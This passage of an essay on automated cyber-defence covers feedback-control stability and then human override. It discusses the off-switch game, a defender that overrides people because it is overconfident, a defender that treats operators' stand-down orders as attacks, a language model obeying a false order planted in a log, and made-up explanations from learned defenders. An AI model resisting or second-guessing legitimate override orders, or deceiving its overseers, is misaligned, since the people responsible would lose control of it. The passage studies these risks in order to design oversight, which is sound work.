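| 5 | −3.1 | 175 | −25 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 362.5 | −12.5 | 10.9 |
| 7 | −0.8 | 100 | 0 | 6.3 |

With a gain of 1.5, the error shrinks to nothing if the readings are up to date and grows if they are a minute old. In practice, the growth would stop once the filter was swinging between fully open and fully shut, but those swings would still harm customers.

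The last two columns both show stable systems, but their effects on customers differ. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026) defines recovery time as the time a system takes to return to within a set distance of normal. If that distance is 10, a system with a gain of 0.5 recovers in three minutes and one with a gain of 0.25 in seven. But the system with the higher gain then overshoots and turns customers away for three minutes, so its error doesn't stay within 10 until minute 7 either. Designers should therefore measure how long the error takes to return to within that distance and stay there, which control engineers call the settling time.

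The limit on the gain falls as the delay grows. With a delay of k minutes, the gain has to stay below 2 × sin(π / (4k + 2)), which is about 0.62 for two minutes and 0.28 for five.

### A measure that must keep falling

Solving the equation works for one filter but seldom for a larger system. A Lyapunov function can be used to prove stability without solving the equation. It assigns a number to each state of the system, zero for the desired state and positive for every other. If this number falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step, the system must approach the desired state.

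For the filter without delay, the square of the error can be used to show stability. It is multiplied by (1 − g)² each minute, so it shrinks exactly when g is between 0 and 2, the same range as before.

With delay, the squared error no longer works. At a gain of 0.5 the error goes from 0 to −25, so its square rises from 0 to 625 even though the defender is stable. The measure has to include the previous error too, because the defender hasn't reacted to all of it yet. For gains above 1/4, one that works is

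V(t) = e(t)² − e(t) × e(t − 1) + g × e(t − 1)²

Substituting the equation for e(t + 1) into this formula gives V(t + 1) = g × V(t). V therefore falls only if g is below 1, which agrees with the first derivation. For example, if V starts at 10,000, it falls to 5,000 and then 2,500 at a gain of 0.5, but rises to 15,000 and then 22,500 at a gain of 1.5.

There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function. If a designer fails to find one, the system may be unstable, or the designer may have missed a function that exists.

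### How long to wait between modes

Suppose the bank's defender has a normal mode and a strict mode in which every customer needs a code. Each mode may be stable on its own, but the system can become unstable if the defender switches between them too quickly, because each switch can undo some of the progress made since the last one.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply a condition on waiting times, which Hespanha and Morse studied in 1999, to AI agents that choose among controllers as they run. Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, which falls at a rate λ, so that waiting τ minutes multiplies it by exp(−λτ). The modes measure the distance from the desired state differently, so a switch can raise the measure by a factor of up to μ. One wait and one switch together multiply it by μ × exp(−λτ), which is less than 1 if

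τ > ln(μ) / λ

If μ is 2 and λ is 0.1 per minute, the defender has to wait about 7 minutes between switches. If it switched every 5 minutes, the measure could fall to 61 per cent of its starting value and then double to 121 per cent. With 10 minutes between switches, the measure would fall to 37 per cent and then rise to at most 74 per cent.

The 7 minutes is an average, so the defender may occasionally switch sooner if longer waits make up for it. It can still enter strict mode as soon as an attack begins.

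Delays lengthen the necessary wait because they reduce λ, the rate of recovery. If slow readings halve λ to 0.05, the wait doubles to 14 minutes. A controller that keeps adjusting its own settings also reduces λ. Eslami and Yu describe the rate of recovery as a budget that delay, adaptation and switching all draw on.

The paper tests the condition by simulating a system with two stable modes. Under the condition, switching should be safe with an average wait of more than 1.30 seconds. The simulated boundary was at about 1.2 seconds according to the paper's text and 1.35 according to a caption, so the prediction was close, though it rests on estimated constants. A second test combined adaptation, delay and switching, and the system settled or diverged as predicted. But in the diverging case the demands were more than eight times the budget, so the test provides little evidence about cases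 near the limit.

Hysteresis can enforce a waiting time. Suppose strict mode starts when failed logins rise above 700 a minute and ends when they fall below 500. If the count can't change by more than 50 a minute, it takes at least 4 minutes to cross the gap of 200. A gap of about 350 would guarantee the 7 minutes. Eslami and Yu prove a general version, in which the guaranteed wait is the gap divided by the fastest possible rate of change.

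The attacker partly controls the rate of change. A program can add 500 failed logins in a minute, and a block can bring the count to zero just as fast, so the guaranteed wait shrinks to almost nothing. A timer is more reliable because it enforces the wait however fast the count changes.

### What control theory has delivered for software

The standard early textbook is *Feedback Control of Computing Systems* by Hellerstein, Diao and colleagues (2004). Much of the work that followed controlled hardware resources, such as processor time and storage. Shevtsov, Berekmeri and colleagues, in *Control-Theoretical Software Adaptation*, reviewed attempts to control the software itself. They searched 41 journals and conferences from 2000 to 2016, found 1,512 papers and kept 42.

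Thirteen of the 42 studies gave formal guarantees, and seven of those analysed stability. Thirteen gave experimental evidence. Most studies described software as non-linear, meaning that doubling a setting may not double its effect, but only 11 used non-linear models. The others used linear approximations, which are easier to build and to prove things about. Most tests were simulations or simple examples, and many studies reported only the experiments that worked.

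The goals were mostly performance, efficiency and reliability, and seldom security. Shevtsov and colleagues note that instability means something different for each goal. For response time it may mean fluctuating speed, whereas for security it may mean periods when the system is more vulnerable. They list as an open question how to turn a quality such as security into a setpoint, the target value that a controller steers towards. The filter had an obvious setpoint because load is easy to measure, but a goal such as "keep the system secure" doesn't come with one.

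Straight-line models go out of date as software changes. *Automated design of self-adaptive software with control-theoretical formal guarantees* (Filieri, Hoffmann and Maggio, 2014) addresses this with a method that automatically builds an approximate model and a controller, then updates the model while the software runs. The paper applies the method to three case studies with different goals. At the bank, such a method could keep re-measuring how many connections one turn of the filter removes, and adjust the defender to keep g at 1/4.

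*Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) combines a controller that predicts events and plans ahead with a second layer that adjusts the controller's settings. Such a defender could prepare for payday before the load rises. But a stability proof for a controller with fixed settings doesn't cover one whose settings keep changing, so the designer also has to show that the second layer changes them slowly enough to keep the system stable.

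### A web server that defended itself

*Feedback Control Applied to Survivability* (Kreidl and Frazier, 2004) describes the best early example from security, a prototype that protected a Linux web server from a worm. The worm scanned for weaknesses, broke in, installed itself and began attacking other machines. Five times a second, the prototype combined readings of network, process and kernel activity into a probability for each stage of the attack. It used those probabilities to choose whether to keep watching, kill a suspicious process, or call for a person to take over.

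The feedback controller and a simple rule-based defender, which treated any single alert as an attack, both stopped the worm. In the three minutes of normal activity beforehand, the rule-based defender targeted a harmless process three times, while the controller never did. The controller also stopped a version of the worm that was missing from its training data.

This is good evidence that combining readings over time prevents needless responses, but it comes from single runs. The controller was also compared with a rule that reacts to every alert, which is easy to outperform. The server was under light load throughout, and Kreidl and Frazier set the controller's thresholds by hand. In another run, the feedback controller killed a harmless process while the worm was still scanning.

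They defined stability as settling into an equilibrium when nothing outside disturbs the system, but then wrote that strict stability "is not of concern" for their type of model. This is because the model treats the server as moving between a fixed set of states with known probabilities, and under broad conditions the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value. Periodic behaviour also counts as stable. By this standard, a defender that blocks an address every other minute forever is stable, because it spends half its time blocking, even though it repeatedly cuts off honest customers behind that address.

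The model also assumed that delays are negligible, so it couldn't be used to find the problem with the late filter. Kreidl later analysed a simpler model in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*. Reviewers rejected the 2010 version because they thought the main model was too simple and its lessons had little practical use. This difficulty is common in the field because the models that people can fully analyse tend to leave out much of what makes a real network hard to defend.

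### Where the proofs stop

*Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (2025) makes roughly the same distinction. Engineers can analyse a simple feedback loop completely, but modern adaptive software has too many interacting parts for that. The paper adds that the MAPE-K loop doesn't require designers to explain how their system achieves control.

Even with the simple filter, stability depends on how many connections one turn removes, and that number can change. Suppose one turn removes 10 connections, and the designer sets the defender's gain to 0.8. If the traffic changes so that one turn removes 20, the gain becomes 1.6 and the swings grow. With a starting gain of 0.25, the effect could become almost four times as strong without the swings growing. Continual updating also helps, but only if the defender detects the change before the swings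 do damage.

The algebra also assumes that the defender can make corrections of any size. If the filter moves the load in steps of 20 percentage points, and the load is 80 per cent when the target is 70, the defender can't reach the target and may switch between 60 and 80 indefinitely. The designer can prevent this by having the defender ignore errors of 10 points or less, but can then prove only that the load settles within 10 points of the target.

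Most of the bank's responses are discrete choices, such as whether to lock an account or leave it open. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) explains that researchers have usually treated such problems with dynamic programming, which finds the best action for every state by working backwards from future costs. The method doesn't scale to networks of practical size. If each of the bank's 40 servers is either healthy or compromised, the network has 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion.

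Splitting up the problem can help. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, Hammar and Stadler (2024) gave each server its own controller, which decides when to recover from an intrusion, and added one that decides how many copies of the service to run. They proved results about the best strategies at both levels, but "best" here means having the lowest expected cost, which is a different property from returning to a desired state.

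Defenders that are stable alone can also become unstable together. Suppose two programs each control a filter with a gain of 0.6, and both act on readings that are a minute old. Either would be stable alone, but if both correct the same error, their gains add up to 1.2 and the swings grow. Checking either program by itself would not reveal this. Eslami and Yu raise the same problem for systems of several agents, where no single agent can verify the stability condition because it depends on quantities that other agents control.

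The designer of a learned defender may not have an equation to analyze. In *Self Managed Systems*, Taylor and Tofts (2004) asked how anyone could check a self-managing system if its control function could be any program. They argued for allowing only functions with known good properties, which would exclude a language model with access to a command line.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed systems in which a language model helps control machines or networks, and found almost no proofs of stability. They show that much of the existing theory would apply to these systems. The time the model takes to answer acts as a delay, a failed call acts as a lost message that leaves the old setting in force, and a wrong answer acts as a disturbance. If the errors had a known limit, the theory would give a limit on how far they could push the system off course. No such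 limit on the errors is known, because a model can be confidently wrong by any amount.

Du and Chan therefore recommend keeping the model out of the fast loop. The model can adjust goals and settings every few seconds or minutes while a simpler controller, proven stable, runs the loop itself. At the bank, the model could propose a gain for the filter, and a separate program would reject anything above 1/4. This seems the most sensible arrangement at present, but it helps only where a simple controller exists, and there isn't one for deciding whose account to lock.

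### An attacker who knows the proof

A proof that the system recovers from a disturbance usually assumes that the disturbance ends. An attacker can keep disturbing the system at the frequency at which it naturally oscillates, which amplifies the error. The delayed filter is stable with a gain of 0.9, but if the attacker raises and lowers the junk traffic by 20 connections a second on a six-minute cycle, the error eventually swings by 200 in each direction. With a gain of 0.25, it would swing by only about 27. A designer who expects attackers should therefore choose a gain well inside the stable range.

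Waiting times give an attacker another opening. If the defender must stay in normal mode for 7 minutes after relaxing, an attacker who sends 200 password guesses a minute can make 1,400 guesses before the defender can respond. The bank can avoid this by requiring a wait only before the defender relaxes, but that leaves it open to the short, timed bursts described earlier.

Moving target defences, by contrast, have to switch often. *MTD-Playground* (2026) tested one such defence against three kinds of attack. When the network changed every 10 seconds, 4 to 20 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 54 to 73 per cent when it changed every 30 seconds. If stability required waiting 30 seconds between changes, such a network would lose most of its protection.

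Security researchers therefore set a maximum time between changes, whereas control engineers set a minimum. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) uses such maximums and random timing to limit what a patient attacker can learn by watching. Its method also makes the network's possible configurations hard to tell apart. The paper acknowledges that it has an argument, but no proof, for the combination of these protections.

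### Stable in the wrong place

A stable defender returns to a particular state, but stability doesn't guarantee that the state is a good one. Suppose the bank's defender locks every flagged account and nobody unlocks them. Each customer logs in once a day, and the detector wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000. The number of open accounts then falls by 0.1 per cent a day. Half the customers are locked out after about 700 days, and more than 97 per cent after ten years.

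The number of unlocked accounts is a valid Lyapunov function for this system because it is zero when everyone is locked out, positive otherwise, and falls by a fixed proportion every day. If staff unlock 1,000 accounts, the defender gradually locks them again, as a stable system should. The defender may even report success, because locking all the bank's accounts also eliminates suspicious logins.

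A system can also have two stable states. In the earlier model of repeated requests, the server recovered from a small backlog but stayed overloaded when more than 20 requests were overdue. A proof that it recovers from small disturbances would be correct but would not apply to large ones. A useful proof therefore has to specify the state the system returns to, how large a disturbance it can recover from, and what happens to customers during recovery.

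### Testing what the proof leaves out

Simulation can include details that make the algebra impossible, such as filters that move in steps, several defenders and customers who retry. But it covers only the cases someone runs. If the bank simulates 1,000 random days and finds no growing swings, they could still occur on about 0.3 per cent of days, or one day a year. That estimate also doesn't account for attackers, who don't choose days at random.

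A simulation called a digital twin can also run alongside the live system and check each response before the defender carries it out. *BALLAST* (2026) uses one for industrial plants, where a defence that rearranges the network may delay commands to the machinery. It requires commands to arrive within 50 milliseconds, a tenth of the plant's control cycle. If a change disrupts the traffic too much, controllers miss commands or fall back to a safe state, and "the defense becomes indistinguishable from an attack". For the bank, a twin could show that isolating a second payment server would overload the other eight. It would need to model load and dependencies accurately, and run fast enough to keep up with the attack.

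Model checking is more thorough. A program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach, and either confirms that a property always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. The bank could check that at least 31 servers always stay in service, or that customers can get back in from every state the defender can create. The second check would reveal the defender that never unlocks accounts. It would also find the two programs that keep adding and removing codes, because their cycle appears as a loop in the model.

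The difficulty is again the number of states. A model that records only how many servers are isolated, and not which ones, has 41 states instead of 1.1 trillion. But it treats the password server like any other, so it can't detect the worst mistake the defender could make. Shevtsov and colleagues point out that both testing and model checking depend on accurate models of the software, which designers often lack.

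Fault injection doesn't need a model. Engineers deliberately cause faults in a test copy of the system and observe what the defender does. They might delay its readings, feed it false alerts, cut its connection to the program that distributes customers among servers, or restart many servers at once. This works best when there is a prediction to test. For example, the filter's formula predicts that with a gain of 0.5, the swings will die out if readings are two minutes late and grow if they are three minutes late. If the swings grow at two minutes, the real system has an extra delay that the designer missed.

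The bank will also want to try some faults on the live system, since a test copy rarely has the same load or customers. It can keep these trials small, and a cap on disruptive actions would limit the damage if the defender reacted badly. But small trials are unlikely to reveal failures that begin only above a certain size.

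## When does human override work?

Proofs and tests will miss some of the defender's failures, so the bank also needs staff who can overrule the defender. They can approve a response before it starts, stop it while it is under way, or reverse it afterwards. A fast attack may leave no time for approval.

### Before, during and after a response

With approval, the defender proposes a response and carries it out only if someone agrees, so it never happens if nobody answers. With a veto, the defender carries out the response unless someone stops it.

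A veto is useful only if the response takes long enough for someone to stop it. Suppose the bank receives a list of 5,000 customers whose passwords have leaked, and the defender resets 100 passwords a minute. If an analyst notices after five minutes that the list is wrong, a veto spares the other 4,500 customers. If the defender had reset all 5,000 at once, the analyst could only have helped them regain access afterwards. Designers can allow time for a veto by having the defender work in stages, though this also slows down correct responses.

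Reversal leaves the most time for thought, but the harm continues until someone acts, and some of it may be permanent.

| Situation at the bank | Effect of waiting ten minutes | Suitable override |
|---|---|---|
| The defender is holding a suspicious login until a code arrives | The customer waits, but no money leaves | Approval before locking the account |
| The defender is resetting a list of passwords | Another 1,000 customers need a new password | Veto |
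| An intruder is copying customer records | Nobody can get the copied records back | Reversal, after the defender cuts the connection |
| A worm is doubling every two minutes | It spreads from one server to 32 | Reversal, after the defender isolates the server |
| The defender has disconnected a server that may need wiping | The intruder can do nothing more there | Approval before wiping |

One incident can call for more than one form of override. If the defender suspects a worm, it should isolate the server without asking, then ask before wiping it.

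Attacks that leave no time for a person to approve the system's response are probably becoming more common. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an attack in which its Claude model broke into several networks with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that defenders now have to react to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can write.

Chess and colleagues wanted human approval to be a setting that owners could change. In IBM's immune system against viruses, a program could ask an administrator for approval before sending a suspect file to the analysis centre. A company that trusted the centre's owner could turn this step off. The system also passed a virus to human experts if its own analysis failed.

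The bank could similarly require approval for wiping a server but not for sending a code. IBM's setting, however, concerned whether a file could leave the company, and a wrong answer would rarely have taken away anyone's access. If the bank stops requiring approval for account locks because the defender did well last month, someone has to notice if its accuracy later falls.

### Fifty-five hours of review a day

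Suppose the bank requires approval for every response. The detector raises about 1,100 flags a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 55 hours, or about seven full shifts. On the day thieves tried 10,000 sessions with stolen passwords, the detector raised about 10,900 flags, which would take 68 shifts to review. The bank can't find 60 extra analysts overnight, so it couldn't review every response in time during a large attack. Agent-Lock's rule of calling a person after more than three medium-risk actions in a minute has the same problem, because it adds work when people are busiest.

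The bank can do more by sending analysts fewer cases than by speeding up their reviews. If the defender first asks each flagged customer for a code, only about 109 sessions a day fail the test, 20 of them from honest customers. Reviewing all 109 takes five and a half hours, less than one shift. An analyst who judged them all correctly would prevent 20 wrongful locks, saving $20,000 at $1,000 each. On the day of the mass attack, about 8,900 sessions would still fail, but all except 20 or so would be hostile. The bank could lock all the accounts that failed without review and help the 20 or so honest customers afterwards. The owners of the other accounts would need new passwords anyway.

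*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the burden of a question into the delay to the task, the interruption to the person, the time the person takes to answer, and any searching the agent does by itself. The interruption still counts if the agent withdraws the question before anyone answers. At the bank, asking the customer for a code works like a search, since it produces evidence without taking up an analyst's time.

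A designer can also train a defender to ask for help less often, but the choice of reward matters. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a workshop held by a NATO research group, includes a proposal for a simple agent that manages decoy servers and can send a "cry for help" to people or other agents. Part of its reward is the number of justified calls divided by the number of false ones. An agent with 10 justified calls and one false one scores 10 on this part, while an agent with 20 justified calls and four false ones scores only 5, although it reported twice as many attacks. A defender trained this way might not call for help when it is unsure whether an attack is real.

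### Supervisors with too little to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who supervise automatic machinery lose the skills they need to take over from it because they rarely use them. Even motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Yet designers leave supervisors the cases that were too hard to automate. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get so little practice on the job.

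Suppose the defender proposes ten server isolations a day and 999 in 1,000 are right. An analyst sees one wrong proposal every 100 days on average. Someone who approves everything without reading it will also be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the bank can't tell from its records whether anyone is paying attention. It could find out by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong, with the action disabled. These tests would also give the analyst some practice at spotting errors.

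Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, compares the human supervisor of an autonomous cyber-defender to the owner of a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, the owner, who has driven less since buying the car, will probably do worse than the car's system. Kott expects people to do even worse in computer defence, where there is too much data and events happen too quickly for them to follow. On this view, the supervisor should leave fast decisions to the defender and take time to adjust its goals and constraints while it keeps running.

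The comparison to a driver fits a worm better than a lockout. A driver has perhaps a second to avoid a collision, but a wrongly locked account can stay locked for hours, and an analyst can easily unlock it. In the 2025 AWS outage, engineers ended the connection errors by disabling automatic failover nearly three hours after monitoring detected the problem.

An analyst also has to understand why a defender acted. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that this is hard with learned defenders, because neural networks store what they learn as numbers that people struggle to interpret. A language model can produce an explanation in words, but the explanation may include made-up evidence, so the analyst also needs to see the original logs.

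Fink and Frincke, in *Autonomic Computing: Freedom or Threat?* (2007), argued that administrators and their employers would insist on the power to intervene because people, not programs, are held responsible for a system's mistakes. They wrote that involving humans in every decision would make autonomous systems pointless, but that attackers would benefit if no human was watching. They expected administrators to spend less time configuring machines and more time writing policy, and the number of skilled troubleshooters to shrink. If that happens, fewer people will be able to take over in an emergency, and new troubleshooters will have fewer routine faults to learn from.

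### What a defender gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it. In the model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is.

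Suppose the bank's defender is considering a response that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the defender first asks an analyst who always judges correctly, the analyst will block the response whenever it would do harm, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8 on average.

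Asking therefore gains 4, so the defender should ask as long as the delay loses less than 4. If each minute of waiting loses 0.5, the analyst has eight minutes to answer.

If U is the value of the action, acting is worth the average of U, and asking a perfect judge is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Asking is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, provided that waiting does no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this, and showed that asking is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the person's answer being related to U. If the person pressed the switch at random, asking would never beat the better of the other two options.

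The gain shrinks as the defender becomes more confident or the analyst makes more mistakes.

| Chance that the response is right | Act at once | Ask an analyst who is never wrong | Ask an analyst who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The fallible analyst is still well worth asking when the defender is 80 per cent certain that its response is good. At 99 per cent, asking the same analyst does more harm than good, because the analyst will stop far more good responses than bad ones. A defender that is completely certain gains nothing from asking even a perfect analyst.

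People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone person. If β is 10, the analyst approves the good response 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time, and asking is worth about 5.4. If β is 20, asking is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting at once.

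An overconfident defender will not ask the analyst when it should. Suppose it calculates a 99 per cent chance that its response is right, but the true chance is 80 per cent. It acts alone because it calculates an expected payoff of 9.7, when the true expected payoff is 4. Asking the analyst, who is wrong one time in ten, would have had an expected payoff of 6.8.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, if the person makes mistakes, a machine will keep deferring only if it is uncertain. It advises against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. But a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). The bank shouldn't let the defender's confidence determine whether the defender asks for approval before a drastic response. A fixed rule can require approval before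 wiping a server, even when the defender is 99 per cent confident.

Some later versions of the game account for the person's attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes a penalty for the mental effort of being asked, even if the person just trusts the machine. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds another penalty when the person steps in. Suppose the bank loses 1 for each question and another 2 when the analyst stops a response. If b is the chance that the response is harmful, asking a perfect analyst instead of acting gains b × (20 − 2) − 1, which is positive only if b is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent.

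### An order from an intruder

In computer security, the person trying to shut down a defensive system may be an attacker. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password could order the shutdown, so a system instructed to resist tampering has reason to treat its own operators' commands as possible attacks.

Let q be the probability that an order to stand down comes from an intruder. Suppose obeying a genuine order saves the bank $100,000 by ending a mistaken response, while obeying a false one costs $1 million. The defender should obey if (1 − q) × 100,000 is greater than q × 1,000,000, or when q is below about 9 per cent.

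On a quiet day, q is probably lower than that. But operators are most likely to want the defender to stop when it is reacting to something. If it has inferred that an attack is under way, it will also rate a false order as more likely. When that inference is wrong, the same error makes the override necessary and reduces the defender's trust in the order.

The defender shouldn't judge whether an override order is genuine. A separate program can check the order by a fixed procedure and, if it is valid, withdraw the defender's permission to act. This is especially important when the defender is a language model, which might obey a false order planted in a log. With a separate check, a real order also takes effect even if the model isn't persuaded by it.

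Fink and Frincke proposed separate digital identities for human supervisors and the systems they supervise, so that each action shows who is responsible for it. At the bank, the program that checks approvals could then require a person's identity and reject the defender's.

### Checking who gave the order

The bank could send override orders over a separate network and have staff sign them with a cryptographic key. An intruder with only an ordinary password then couldn't stop the defender. But a signature proves only that someone used the key, so it doesn't help if an intruder has stolen the device that holds the key or tricked its owner into signing. The separate network may also depend on the same cable, power supply or login server as the main one. Facebook's engineers lost their emergency network along with the normal one in 2021.

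An emergency account lets staff in when the usual login system is down or the defender has locked them out. The bank could keep the credentials on a hardware key in a safe and exempt the account from automatic locks. The exemption makes the account valuable to a thief, because the defender can't lock it. An account that nobody uses may also stop working without anyone noticing. The bank should test it every few months and alert several managers each time someone logs in with it.

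Requiring two administrators to approve an order makes a false one harder to issue. If an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling any one administrator's credentials, and the risks are independent, the chance of controlling both approvers' credentials is 1 in 10,000. But the risks are often linked, for example when both administrators sign in through the same server. If half of the break-ins that expose one administrator's credentials also expose the other's, the chance is 1 in 200.

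A second person also adds delay. If each administrator answers within ten minutes 90 per cent of the time, both do so only about 81 per cent of the time. The bank could require two people to switch off the whole defender but let one analyst reverse a single account lock, since a false order to do that would expose only that account.

A response that expires unless someone renews it can end even when staff can't send an order. If the defender isolates the password server for 30 minutes and locks everyone out, the server comes back without anyone's help. However, an intruder also regains access if nobody has dealt with them by then. Renewals also take staff time. If the bank has 40 blocks in force and each needs renewing every half hour, staff face 80 decisions an hour. At three minutes each, that is four hours of work every hour, and staff will probably start renewing blocks without checking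 them.

Orders to stand down can also expire. If the defender resumes work after 30 minutes unless someone renews the order, a forged order does less damage, but engineers in the middle of a repair have to remember to renew theirs.

### Defenders cut off from people

Some defenders have to work where human operators' orders can't reach them. The NATO research group that held the workshop designed one for military vehicles and other platforms. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) describes it as a defence for systems that people operating them can't easily reach or protect quickly enough. An enemy may jam the radio link, or the crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection. Kott warns that hostile software may also degrade or fake the connection to a monitoring centre.

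*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), the group's full design, sets out how the defender should consult people. For example, when the defender has confined a suspicious program, it sends its control centre a query about whether to delete it. If it receives an authenticated order, it checks whether it can carry the order out, then replies that it will or explains why it can't. Before deleting the program, it checks whether other services depend on it, and afterwards it reports the result. If the control centre doesn't reply, the defender decides for itself.

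An enemy who jams the link therefore also removes the supervision. Military designers may have to accept this. In the architecture, the risk that the defender might "break" a friendly computer is weighed against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the defender did nothing. An online bank rarely faces such a choice. If its analysts don't answer, its defender can ask for a code or disconnect a server, and postpone any permanent action until an analyst responds.

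The design also limits destructive actions, which the defender may take only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. A controller with a link to the defender must be able to observe, direct and modify it, and to request data that helps show whether it is still trustworthy. The design calls for protected keys to guard against impersonation. A security chip can check the defender's software when the computer starts, but according to the architecture, this won't catch tampering while the software is running.

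The workshop report describes four levels of human control for agents with limited communications.

| Level | What the agent may do | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Act automatically, perhaps without reporting, with no human override | Holding a suspicious session |
| Prepared routine | Act on an order, or on a default agreed in advance if none comes | Isolating a server |
| Joint decision | Wait for outside information, with no default | Wiping a server |
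| Delegation | Pass the action to another agent or a person | Giving a difficult case to an analyst |

The reflex level can go without an override only if its reflexes are mild. Even when the defender only puts a session on hold, a bank's help desk should be able to release it.

Workshop participants also discussed how to prevent an agent from taking undesirable destructive actions. Their report suggests judging the danger by how much harm the agent could do and how far it could reach, and giving it no more reach than its mission needs. Manual overrides and actions that require human input to start would keep the agent subject to human judgement. Some researchers wanted such limits from the start, while others preferred to let agents learn freely in simulation first, so that the agents could find solutions people wouldn't think of.

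Another approach is to give the agent an ethical code, but according to the report, even a good code can fail if the agent gets misleading information from its sensors. Another possibility in the report is an agent that destroys itself if anyone changes its rules. An intruder couldn't redirect such an agent, but could destroy it by changing a single rule.

The architecture required human control in principle, but its roadmap left detailed work on human interaction and trustworthiness until the last phase, after about five years spent developing agents that could plan, act and learn. A bank should do this work first, because its staff should show that they can stop an automated defender before the bank lets it isolate servers.
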